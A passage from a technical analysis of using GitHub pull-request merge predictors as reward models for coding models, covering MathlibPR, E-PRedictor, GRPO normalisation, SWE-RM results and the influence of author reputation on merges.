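| Code, as encoded by CodeBERT | Code | 0.815 |

Removing the encoded code lowers the model's score by 0.001. This is an awkward result for a prospective reward model, because the reward is supposed to improve the code. Chen and colleagues suggest that the code in different PRs has little in common, so the model learns little from past examples that applies to new ones. The short input is another possible explanation. They cut the text at 128 tokens, perhaps a dozen lines, and gave the model none of the surrounding code. Even a human reviewer couldn't say much about most PRs from that excerpt.

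The description is more useful, but it isn't obvious why. A clear description may be a sign of careful work. Descriptions also contain templates and habitual phrases that can identify a project or a regular contributor, so some of the signal attributed to the text may come from context. Identifying projects can't be the whole explanation, since the encoded inputs still raised the average AUC from 0.743 to 0.763 in projects absent from the training data.

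Differences between projects also inflate the headline AUC of 0.816, which is pooled across projects. Among ten popular projects, the average AUC within a single project was 0.694 when the model learned from that project's own earlier PRs. When Chen and colleagues trained on all projects but one and tested on the one left out, the AUC was 0.763.

Labelling errors may explain some of the differences between projects. According to the labels, Angular, a toolkit for building web applications, rejected 79% of its PRs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to high standards, but it could also be because maintainers copied accepted changes into the code by hand and the labelling rules missed them. Chen and colleagues looked for such cases, for example by searching the last three comments for words such as "landed". When they checked a sample of the PRs this rule marked as merged, 75.8% of the labels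 were correct.

Joshi and Kahani (2024), in *Comparative Study of Reinforcement Learning in GitHub Pull Request Outcome Predictions*, used reinforcement learning to train a model that predicts the outcome of an existing PR. Using a merge predictor as a reward model is different because its prediction becomes the reward for a model that writes code. With 72 features of the PR, they report a G-mean (usually the geometric mean of the recalls on the two outcomes) of 0.827. The G-mean rises to 0.884 with the PR's discussion alone, but a freshly generated patch has no discussion.

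### Mathlib, where every candidate already builds

The most direct test of judging a change from its content comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions and proofs, and a program called the kernel checks that each proof is valid. Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library, has over 1.9 million lines by more than 500 contributors, and about 300 PRs are waiting for review. In *MATHLIBPR*, Xie and colleagues built a benchmark from Mathlib's history, using only PR versions that had passed its build checks.

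This restriction removes the easiest part of the task, much as a test removes patch D from the CSV example. Mathlib's reviewers still have to decide whether a result has the right name, is in the right file, duplicates something in the library, or should be more general. Working code isn't always acceptable in ordinary software either. Maintainers who re-judged AI-written patches rejected many that had passed their tests.

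Xie and colleagues started from 33,444 closed PRs and used old build records to find versions that had compiled. They kept 15,895 versions, which they call snapshots, from 12,063 PRs.

- A merge-ready snapshot is the version that Mathlib accepted. There are 11,409 of these.
- A snapshot is not merge-ready if the author revised it before acceptance, or if Mathlib never merged the PR. There are 4,486 of these, and only 799 belong to PRs that were never merged.

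The other 3,687 are early versions of successful PRs, and Xie and colleagues paired each with the accepted version of the same PR.

Fan and colleagues labelled the first draft of an eventually accepted change as merged, whereas MathlibPR labels such a draft as not ready. MathlibPR's convention suits a reward model better, because the label describes the code the model receives rather than a later revision. But it can mislabel a good draft as not ready if the author revised it only because someone else renamed a lemma it depends on.

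Xie and colleagues gave the models evidence in three stages, none of which included reviewers' comments or discussions. The first contained the diff, the changed files, some of the files they import, and short summaries of Mathlib's guides to naming, style and documentation. The second added the output of automatic checks on matters such as style, imports and file placement. The third added the PR's title and description. In every stage, the model had to return a verdict of "ready", "not ready" or "uncertain", a readiness score from 0 to 1, and ratings on eight criteria.

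### High approval rates and few rejections

Four open models judged the full benchmark. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged samples of 500 ready and 500 not-ready snapshots. The agents could also search a copy of the repository but had no access to the internet or the Git history. The table gives the results with all three stages of evidence.

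| System | Ready snapshots recognised | Not-ready snapshots recognised | Balanced accuracy | Valid outputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 2.3% | 36.0% | 92.9% | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.3% | 0.0% | 24.1% | 97.0% | 0.484 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 13.5% | 0.531 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill | 0.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 11.3% | 0.516 |
| Codex | 92.0% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 99.9% | 0.613 |
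| Claude Code | 38.0% | 12.0% | 25.0% | 56.2% | 0.662 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns. Always answering "ready" would score 50%, and tossing a coin would score the same on average. But Xie and colleagues count "uncertain", malformed and late outputs as errors for both kinds of snapshot, so a system that always abstained would score 0%. A score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that a system's verdicts are worse than chance. Kimina, a model trained to prove theorems, scored 4.5% mainly because almost 89% of its outputs were invalid, all of them blocks of Lean code instead of reviews.

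Codex approved 92% of the ready snapshots but also about 83% of the others, so its approval is weak evidence that a snapshot is ready. Claude Code reached a clear verdict on only about 389 of 1,000 snapshots and was right on about 250 of those, or 64%. Codex was right on about 520 of 958, or 54%. Claude Code may still not be the better judge. Over a third of its attempts ran past the limit of 300 seconds per snapshot, and the snapshots it finished could have been easier.

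Codex rarely rejected a snapshot, but its rejections were more accurate than chance. It marked about 83 snapshots as not ready and was right about 60 of them, in a sample where half were not ready.

Best-of-n selection uses scores instead of verdicts, so the AUC matters more here than the recalls. Counting only valid outputs, the AUC ranged across the three stages from 0.589 to 0.632 for Codex and from 0.659 to 0.688 for Claude Code. Neither agent had information about the author. These values are somewhat higher than the 0.53 to 0.57 that code or text features alone reached on Gerrit, though the projects and labels are too different for a strict comparison. The results modestly support the second premise, that a model can recover part of the merge decision from the change and the code around it.

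More evidence did not help the agents. Both had their highest AUC in the first stage, before they received the automatic checks and the description. With 500 snapshots of each kind, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be chance, but the results show no sign of the large benefit that E-PRedictor got from the description. One reason could be that the prompt told the models to treat the description only as a statement of intent. Another is that nobody had trained these models on merge outcomes, as the developers of OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, did with their critic. A model needs to see many outcomes to learn which descriptions tend to accompany a merge.

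### Lenient in one test, strict in another

Codex approved too much, but language models can also reject correct code. Cihan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash whether short Python functions were correct. Given a description of the problem, GPT-4o was right about 68.5% of 492 AI-written functions, compared with 52.4% for always answering "incorrect". However, it approved only 42% of 164 reference solutions, all of which pass their tests, while Gemini approved 67%.

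Both models are now old, but Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, describe the same tendency in five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They paired a correct and a faulty solution for each of more than 700 programming tasks and asked the models whether each solution met its requirement. The models often rejected correct code. They did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version, perhaps because asking for a correction suggests that the code is wrong.

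The prompts in MathlibPR also asked for blockers and required changes, and Codex still approved nearly everything. So how readily a language model approves changes depends on the model, the question and the wording. Developers who use a cutoff to filter training data would have to reset that cutoff for each new model or prompt.

### An early draft against the accepted version

Comparing the 3,687 pairs is the test closest to what a reward model has to do. The two versions in a pair have the same author and purpose, so context features barely help to tell them apart. Xie and colleagues counted a pair as correct when the accepted version had the higher score, and a tie as half correct. Given all the evidence, DeepSeek scored 51.1% and Qwen 49.1%. The two theorem provers returned valid outputs for too few pairs to draw any conclusion.

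This poor result covers only two open models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of 2026. Xie and colleagues report no figure for the agents, which were the better systems, because the agents' samples contained fewer than 15 complete pairs per stage. The agents' results on single snapshots probably also understate what their models could do, since Codex ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to "none", so it answered without working through the problem first.

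Xie and colleagues leave a comparison with Mathlib's reviewers to future work, so it is unclear whether an AUC of 0.66 is far from human performance or fairly close to it. Some early versions may differ from the accepted one by a single comment, and an expert might struggle to pick the right one.

They checked whether the labels reflect visible problems. Of 30 PRs that Mathlib never merged, 20 had a documented technical concern, and the evidence given to the models supported that concern in 15 of them. For the other 15 PRs, the label may reflect timing, an author who gave up, or a concern that nobody wrote down. But removing all never-merged PRs from the benchmark changed the AUCs by less than one percentage point, so noise in these labels can't explain the weak results.

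In another small check, Xie and colleagues compared the reasons given for 12 correct "not ready" verdicts with the reviewers' documented objections. The reasons matched at least partly in all six verdicts from Codex and Claude Code. In the six from DeepSeek and Goedel, the reasons were unrelated to the objections, so DeepSeek's few correct rejections may have been luck.

### Two kinds of snapshot, two kinds of diff

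The first-stage results point to a problem in the data. DeepSeek's AUC was 0.405, and it scored the accepted version higher in only 38.0% of pairs. A model with no understanding of Mathlib should get about half of them right. With more than 3,500 usable pairs, a gap of 12 percentage points can't be chance, so something about the accepted versions consistently lowered their scores.

The cause may be harmless, since accepted versions may contain more lemmas and documentation, which would give a critical model more to criticise. But Xie and colleagues also reconstructed the two kinds of snapshot differently. For accepted versions, they used the patch from the commit that entered Mathlib's main branch, while for not-ready versions they computed all differences between the PR's branch and the point where it had split off. These procedures may produce different text for the same code.

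The automatic checks added in the second stage also differ. Some accepted snapshots lacked historical results, so Xie and colleagues ran a style checker themselves and marked its output with a separate header, which only accepted snapshots can carry. DeepSeek's AUC rose to 0.514 in this stage, but some of the increase could come from the different format or cleaner check results rather than better judgement of the code.

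An untrained model has no reason to associate the header with acceptance. A model trained on the benchmark would have one, and Xie and colleagues propose exactly this kind of training. They point out that the pairs provide a natural preference signal for a reward model. A standard way to use such pairs is to give each version a score $s$ and minimise

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{\text{accepted}} - s_{\text{early}})}}$$

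The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, and it falls as the accepted version's score rises above the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both, such as the author's reputation, cancels out. This is an advantage over training on single PRs, where the score can depend mostly on the author's record.

A difference in format does not cancel out, because the accepted version always comes from one procedure and the early version from the other. A model could reach high pair accuracy by recognising the procedure, yet be no help in choosing between two new patches that come from the same generator in the same format. Before training on the pairs, developers should rebuild both versions in the same way and run the same checks on each. They could also train a simple classifier on the headers and diff format alone. If it can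 pick out the accepted version, a model trained on the pairs could still use the same shortcut.

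## Why an accurate merge predictor can be a poor reward

A merge predictor's AUC reflects how well it separates merged from unmerged changes across projects, authors and tasks, and how well it orders candidate changes for the same task in the same project (within-task ranking). A tool that sorts a maintainer's queue benefits from both abilities. A reward model needs within-task ranking, but a predictor can have a high AUC even if it can't rank candidates within a task.

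### An AUC of 0.81 from the project's name

Suppose a lenient project merges 90 of its 100 PRs and a strict project merges 30 of 100. A model that receives only the project's name scores every PR at the lenient project 0.9 and every PR at the strict one 0.3. Its AUC comes from comparing each of the 120 merged PRs with each of the 80 unmerged ones, counting ties as half correct.

| Merged PR from | Unmerged PR from | Pairs | Counted as correct |
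|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient project | Strict project | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Lenient project | Lenient project | 900 | 450 |
| Strict project | Strict project | 2,100 | 1,050 |
| Strict project | Lenient project | 300 | 0 |
| Total | | 9,600 | 7,800 |

The AUC is 7,800/9,600, or 0.81. The model is also perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the PRs scored 0.9 are merged, as are 30% of those scored 0.3. But if the CSV library from the running example is the lenient project, patches A, B, C and D all score 0.9. Best-of-n selection then picks among them at random, so D, which duplicates the last row, is as likely to be chosen as A.

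Real predictors receive much more than a project's name, but some of their accuracy also comes from differences between projects. E-PRedictor's AUC was 0.816 across projects and averaged 0.694 within single projects. Even a single-project AUC doesn't measure how well a predictor ranks changes written for the same task, because it mostly compares changes that different people wrote for different purposes.

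Results from Shum and colleagues suggest how far the two abilities can diverge. They used several reward models to score 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, a coding model, at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the reward models had similar AUCs, 0.783 for SWE-RM and 0.776 for the older SWE-Gym verifier. Without selection, Qwen3-Coder-Flash solves 51.6% of the tasks. Choosing the best of 32 attempts with SWE-RM raised this to 62.0%, while choosing with the SWE-Gym verifier lowered it slightly to 51.2%.

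Shum and colleagues calculate the AUC over all 16,000 attempts together. About half of the attempts succeeded, which gives some 64 million pairs of a successful and an unsuccessful attempt. At most 128,000 of these pairs, about one in 500, involve two attempts at the same task. The AUC therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between attempts at different tasks, and a reward model could score well by recognising which tasks are hard. Poor ranking may not be the only reason the SWE-Gym verifier failed, because it accepts only about 32,000 tokens and most attempts are longer.

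### Splitting the score into context and change

The two abilities are easier to separate when the merge probability $p$ is in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a(\text{context}) + b(\text{context}, \text{change})$$

The context is everything that exists before the generator writes a patch, including the project, the task, the author's history and the time. The term $a$ is the average score of the patches the generator would write in that context, and $b$ is how far a particular patch's score is above or below this average. For the project-name model, $a$ is 2.20 at the lenient project and −0.85 at the strict one, and $b$ is always 0.

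Suppose a developer uses the log-odds as the reward $r$. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a generator with parameters $\theta$ writes patch $y$ in context $x$. Reinforcement learning moves $\theta$ along the policy gradient, which is the average of $r\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the generator's own patches. Each patch pushes $\theta$ in the direction that would make that patch more likely, with a force proportional to its reward. The context term contributes

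$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[a(x)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = a(x)\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = a(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible patches sum to 1 whatever $\theta$ is, so a bonus that every patch receives cannot make them all more likely.

This is only true on average. In a single update the generator has written just a few patches, and a bonus of 2.20 pushes up whichever ones they happen to be. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes this source of noise. The generator writes several patches for the same task, and the training algorithm replaces each reward $r_i$ with an advantage:

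$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward in the group and $s_r$ is the standard deviation. Adding $a$ to every reward raises the mean by $a$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the context term cancels within every group. *PearlVLA* (2026), which uses the same formula to refine robots' action plans, makes the same point about state-specific reward offsets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as depending only on how a sample compares with other samples for the same prompt.

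The cancellation is exact for log-odds but not for probabilities, which most merge predictors output. If two patches have log-odds 0.5 above and 0.5 below the average for their task, their probabilities differ by 0.21 at the strict project but by only 0.09 at the lenient one, because the same difference in log-odds makes a smaller difference in probability near 1. Dividing by the standard deviation largely corrects this, as does using the log-odds as the reward.

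### What remains after the context cancels

In group-relative training, a merge predictor is only as good as $b$. Because $b$ also depends on the context, context features can still affect the ranking. Some of this influence is desirable, so patch A's new test should earn more credit in a project that insists on tests than in one that has none. But a predictor trained on a maintainer's queue may also learn that reviewers accept a 420-line rewrite from a veteran and reject it from a newcomer. The developer has to enter something in the author fields when scoring the generator's patches, and patch B might score close to A with a veteran's record but far below it with a newcomer's. Removing the author fields doesn't fully solve the problem, since code can contain hints about who wrote it.

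Another problem arises when $b$ hardly varies. The table shows how a model that reads code well and a model that relies almost entirely on the context might score the four CSV patches.

| Patch | Score from the code reader | Advantage | Score from the context-based model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +1.41 | 0.899 | −1.41 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.901 | +1.41 |
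| D | 0.10 | −1.41 | 0.900 | 0 |

The context-based model's scores differ by at most 0.002, perhaps because C has a longer description. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into an advantage as large as the code-reading model's. The project-name model would do less harm because its scores are identical, so the advantages are zero.

With two patches in a group, the formula gives +1 and −1 whatever the size of the difference between their rewards. *GradAlign* (2026) uses this case to prove that the division can change the direction of the expected gradient when rewards are not simply 0 or 1, which is true of merge probabilities.

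One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division for giving some tasks more weight than others. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weights for pass-or-fail rewards. If a share $q$ of the attempts at a task pass, GRPO gives an improvement on that task a weight of $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, while Dr. GRPO gives every task a weight of 1. GRPO's weight is 2 when half of the attempts pass and about 10 when 99% do.

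There are arguments for keeping the division. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) credits it with making training more stable, and the textbook on human feedback warns that dropping it gives less weight to questions on which only a few attempts succeed, though such questions can be valuable for learning. Without the division, the reward differences from a context-based merge predictor may also be too small to teach the generator much.

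*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a generator more slowly than a less accurate one if its reward variance is lower. Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the outputs that a given generator produces for a given prompt. The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. Shrinking all score differences within each task tenfold cuts $V$ a hundredfold and raises this lower bound by a factor of about 4.6. In some of the paper's experiments, a learned reward with a higher variance gave better results than the true reward.

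Multiplying the scores by a constant increases the variance. But if the developer sets the constant from the spread of scores over a whole dataset, most of that spread may be due to $a$, and the differences within each task will stay small. Razin and colleagues also show that the same reward model can have a high variance for one generator and a low variance for another, so a developer has to measure the variance on the generator they will train.

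Developers can also leave out tasks on which the scores barely differ. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The part of the gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the part from regularisation, penalties that don't depend on the task, stayed about the same. Training only on the high-variance prompts improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution. For a merge predictor, this filter would remove groups like the one in the table's last two columns. It would keep a group in which one patch scores far above the others because of its long description, even though that difference can be just as uninformative.

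Features that the generator controls matter much more once $a$ is gone. Description length may add very little to the AUC when most of it comes from author and project features, but it can account for much of the difference in score between four patches for one bug.

### Yes-or-no rewards

A developer could also turn the score into a yes-or-no reward, for example 1 for every patch that scores above 0.5. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with such rewards. Their central quantity is

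$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good attempts that receive the reward, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad attempts that receive it. $J$ is TPR minus FPR. On average, the advantage of a good attempt exceeds that of a bad one by $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Training therefore improves the generator when $J$ is positive, makes it worse when $J$ is negative, and pushes it in neither direction when $J$ is zero. Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward, and the results changed direction at $J = 0$, as predicted.

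Across the two projects, the project-name model approves 90 of the 120 merged PRs and 10 of the 80 unmerged ones, which gives it a high $J$ of 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. But its $J$ is zero within each project, because it approves every PR in the lenient project and none in the strict one. The random forest that Pansuriya and colleagues trained on human and agent PRs approves nearly everything both within and across projects, and its $J$ is only about 0.05 even across projects.

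A small positive $J$ doesn't guarantee success, because the analysis assumes that errors depend only on whether an attempt is good. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had their rewards flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. It also points out that, at the same $J$, approving bad code does more harm than rejecting good code. A predictor that approves nearly everything makes the more harmful error.

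Errors that differ between attempts at the same task also seem to be especially harmful. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups left the best validation result within 2 points of normal training, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because many groups contain only correct or only incorrect attempts. Flipping all the rewards in such a group creates no difference between them, so the error has no effect on training. But if eight attempts are all correct and the reward model rejects one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65.

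### Where the context term does matter

When a developer filters training data, $a$ no longer cancels. Suppose the developer keeps every PR with a score of at least 0.8. With the project-name model, the developer would keep all 100 PRs from the lenient project, including the 10 that its maintainers rejected, and none of the 30 that the strict project merged.

A predictor that also reads the code would reduce this bias but not remove it. The cutoff score of 0.8 is 1.39 in log-odds. At the lenient project, where $a$ is 2.20, a patch can reach the cutoff with a $b$ of −0.81, so it can be clearly worse than average. At the strict project, where $a$ is −0.85, a patch needs a $b$ of 2.23, so its odds of being merged must be more than nine times those of an average patch there. The filtered data would overrepresent the habits of projects that accept almost every patch.

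The developer could instead keep the best quarter of the patches for each task, which removes $a$, but this would keep one patch even when all four are bad and discard three when all four are good. To decide whether the best patch is good enough, the developer needs an absolute score calibrated for the project and the generator. The developer could at least exclude D by applying the merge score only to patches that pass the tests, as Masud and colleagues recommend for subjective qualities.

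The cutoff also has a large effect. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used a mathematics reward model to judge 750 answers to problems that are hard to check automatically. With a cutoff of 1 on the model's own scale, it approved 91.7% of the correct answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones. Raising the cutoff to 7 lowered these rates to 62.4% and 18.1%.

A fixed cutoff can also make $a$ affect reinforcement learning again. If the reward is 1 for scores above 0.8 and 0 for scores below it, four patches for the lenient project may all receive 1, while four patches for the strict project all receive 0. Every advantage is then zero, although the original scores differed.

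Sometimes a developer wants the context term. An agent deciding whether a PR is worth a maintainer's time should consider that a strict project rejects most PRs. That rejection rate helps predict the project's decision, but it doesn't make the patch any better or worse.

### What SWE-RM's training runs show

The SWE-RM experiments, from December 2025, are the closest evidence on which properties a reward model for coding agents needs. SWE-RM takes its labels from fail-to-pass tests rather than merges. These tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The experiments can therefore help in choosing measures for a merge predictor, but not in choosing its labels.

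The two early versions of the reward model were about equally good at selection, but one made training collapse. That version had a lower AUC and worse calibration. Shum and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs a high AUC and good calibration as well as good selection. They also plotted each version's scores for 32 attempts at each of eight randomly chosen tasks. The stable version's scores separated successes from failures, while the other version's scores for successes and failures overlapped.

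This comparison has several possible explanations. Both versions learned from 20,000 attempts, but the stable one had two successes for every failure, taken from several coding models and datasets. The unstable one had one success for every four failures, taken from a single dataset and a coding model other than the one it would score. The AUC is pooled across tasks, so some of the gap between the versions could come from recognising hard tasks, which doesn't help in group-relative training. A difference in how the versions rank a task's attempts below the top one is at least as plausible a cause. Best-of-32 selection depends only on which attempt ranks first, whereas training uses the scores of all 16 attempts in a group.

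Perfect calibration also does not guarantee the same expected policy gradient as true correctness, although Shum and colleagues argue that it does. The project-name model is perfectly calibrated, but its expected gradient is zero, whereas training on the true outcome would favour good patches over bad ones. Calibration only ensures that a score matches the average outcome among the attempts that receive it, and those attempts can include both patch A and patch D.

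Shum and colleagues tested how training data affects a reward model by varying the ratio of successes to failures while keeping the total fixed. The table shows the results on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Successes to failures | AUC | Calibration error | Tasks solved with best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
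| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The ratio has a large effect on calibration and little effect on AUC or selection. Much of the calibration error probably comes from a mismatch in base rates. At 1:8, 11% of the training examples are successes, while Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds about 67% of the time. A model that always predicted 0.11 would have an error of 0.56, close to the 0.541 in the table. Like the shift from balanced training weights, this mismatch should do little harm when only comparisons within a group matter, but it would ruin a filter with a fixed cutoff. Merge predictors have a similar mismatch, because maintainers accept 80% or 90% of the PRs in many datasets and may accept far fewer of a generator's raw attempts.

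More data helped both calibration and selection. With 500 examples, the calibration error was 0.481, about seven times as high as with 100,000. With fewer than 5,000, selection could get worse as the number of attempts grew, perhaps because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad attempt that the model scores far too high. Selection improved up to about 25,000 examples but improved little beyond that. Merge records can easily supply this many labels, though few of them compare two patches for the same task.

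Input length also mattered. A version limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and selection with it solved 67.4% of the tasks. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score all of the attempts, and selection solved 74.4% of the tasks. E-PRedictor, by comparison, cut its text input at 128 tokens.

In reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues gained 3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified by adding SWE-RM's score to the test-based reward. In the combined reward, a passing attempt receives at least 1 and a failing attempt at most 1, so the learned score can never rank a failure above a success. Training with SWE-RM alone led to faster progress at first but a weaker final result than the combination.

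| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone does about as well as the tests, which is encouraging for learned rewards in general. The poorly calibrated model does much worse, but it was trained on only 5,000 attempts by a different coding model, so poor calibration may not be the only reason.

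How a developer combines the two signals also matters. Tao and colleagues found that a weighted sum of a reward model's score and a correctness check gave 55.9 to 58.7 points on mathematics problems with easily checked answers, while their method reached 62.0. Their method rescales the reward model's scores separately for answers that pass the check and answers that fail, and keeps each group within a fixed range. The rescaling removes any part of the score that all answers to a question share, including $a$.

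### What a merge predictor would have to report

A useful check on any proposed measure is how well the project-name model would do on it.

| Measure | Result for the project-name model |
|---|---|
| AUC across projects | 0.81 |
| Calibration error across projects | 0 |
| Average AUC within tasks | 0.50 |
| Share of score variance that lies between tasks | 100% |
| Gain from best-of-n selection over a random choice | 0 |

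A merge predictor can do well on the first two measures without being useful as a reward. The within-task AUC should be reported with its distribution across tasks, because a good average can hide many tasks on which the ranking is close to random. Tao and colleagues took the answers from one training step and computed a separate AUC for each question that had both correct and incorrect answers. The mean was 0.79 and the median 0.92, but 13.7% of the questions had an AUC between 0.4 and 0.6.

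Group-relative training removes the share of the score's variance that lies between tasks. *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports this share for a molecule generator, with the starting structure in place of the task. Developers of a merge predictor should measure both this share and the spread within each task, using patches from the generator they intend to train.

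The developers should also check calibration within each task. If the model is calibrated this way and scores one patch 0.2 higher than another for the same bug, maintainers will accept patches like the first about 20 percentage points more often. The developers should then change the author and project fields while keeping the patches the same, and report how often the ranking changes. They should repeat this test by changing the length of the description but not the code.

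Within-task measures are hard to compute from the merge record because most tasks have only one PR. Comparisons can come from early and accepted versions of the same PR, like those in MathlibPR, or from competing PRs for the same issue. The most direct test is to have maintainers judge several generated patches for each task without knowing the predictor's scores. With one pair of patches from each of 400 tasks, the margin of error on the share of correctly ordered pairs is about five percentage points, enough to distinguish a predictor that orders 56% of pairs correctly from random guessing.

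## How social factors enter the score

Group-relative training removes any part of the score that all patches for a task share. This includes the direct effect of an author's reputation, since a generator submits every patch from the same account. But reputation can also affect the score through the code. If trusted authors write in a recognisable way, a model trained on merges can learn to reward that style, which differs between patches. The harm depends on how much merges are influenced by who submits and where, and on how much a patch reveals about its author.

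### Who submits and who decides

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Pull Request Decision Explained*, collected 3,347,937 closed PRs from 11,230 GitHub projects. They used logistic regression to relate merge decisions to factors proposed in earlier research. Their main model has 46 factors and gives each project its own baseline merge rate. The most important factor, whether a PR's submitter also made the decision on it, accounts for 31% of the variance the model explains. The number of changed lines and the presence of tests each account for 0.01% or less.

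PRs were less likely to be merged when the submitter made the decision. Merging requires permission from the project, so submitters without it can only close their own PRs.

A reward model can't use this factor, because nobody knows who will decide on a patch that doesn't have a PR yet. Three others in the top five are also unknown at that point: how long the PR stayed open, whether it received comments, and how much reviewing experience the person deciding had. Only the author's core membership in the project is known beforehand, and it accounts for 5%. In the main model, an increase of one standard deviation in core membership multiplies the odds of a merge by 1.29, but among PRs that someone else decided on, it multiplies them by only 1.02 or 1.13, depending on which other variables the model includes. Much of core members' advantage may therefore come from their right to merge their own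 work, sometimes without human review, rather than from lenient colleagues.

In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (January 2026), Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues compared 6,618 human PRs with 33,596 PRs from five AI coding agents. They fitted a regression with 64 features to each group, then removed one family of features at a time to measure how much the fit worsened. Submitter attributes, such as follower count and whether the submitter also integrated the PR, accounted for 69% of the human model's explanatory power and 76% of the agent model's. Change size and commits accounted for about 4% in both, and the description for less than 1%.

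In this study, self-integration multiplies the odds of a merge by 219 for human PRs and 5,419 for agent PRs. An odds ratio in the thousands suggests leakage. The submitter was also the integrator in 78% of merged agent PRs. If the raw odds ratio were close to the adjusted one, the same would be true of only about one in 1,600 unmerged agent PRs, even though authors often close their own PRs. The field is probably almost never positive unless the PR was merged. The unmerged group also includes open PRs, which have no integrator yet. The 69% and 76% are therefore weak evidence about how much reviewers rely on an author's reputation.

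### The project's history with agents

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., September 2026) uses a cleaner measure, the share of agent PRs a repository had merged before a given PR opened. The paper calculates this share for 1,262 PRs that fix performance problems, such as a program repeating the same computation, selected from 71,677 agent PRs. Six agents submitted these fixes to 582 repositories, which merged 57% of those they had decided on.

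| Earlier agent PRs that the repository had merged | Closed fixes | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 165 | 33% |
| 40% to 91% | 521 | 57% |
| Over 91% | 255 | 84% |

Raising the earlier merge rate from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a merge by 13.7 (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 30.0), after controlling for the agent, the description, and the content and size of the fix. Neither the type of inefficiency nor the presence of tests made a detectable difference, but the share of changed lines that were deletions did. This share was 0.26 in merged fixes and 0.15 in rejected ones, so fixes that replaced code were more likely to be merged than fixes that mostly added it.

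Merge rates also varied by agent. Repositories merged 73% of the fixes from OpenAI's Codex, 50% from GitHub Copilot and 30% from Cognition's Devin. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) also found Codex well ahead across agent PRs of all kinds, with 83% merged, but Devin's rate (54%) was higher than Copilot's (43%).

Part of the gap between agents comes from who can merge. Codex submits PRs through the account of its human operator, who merged 81% of the successful fixes. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so someone else has to accept their work. Yoshioka and colleagues trained a separate model for each agent, and their results fit this explanation. Outcomes were much easier to predict for Codex (AUC 0.997) than for Copilot (0.775) or Devin (0.810), and submitter attributes were the strongest family of features only for Codex.

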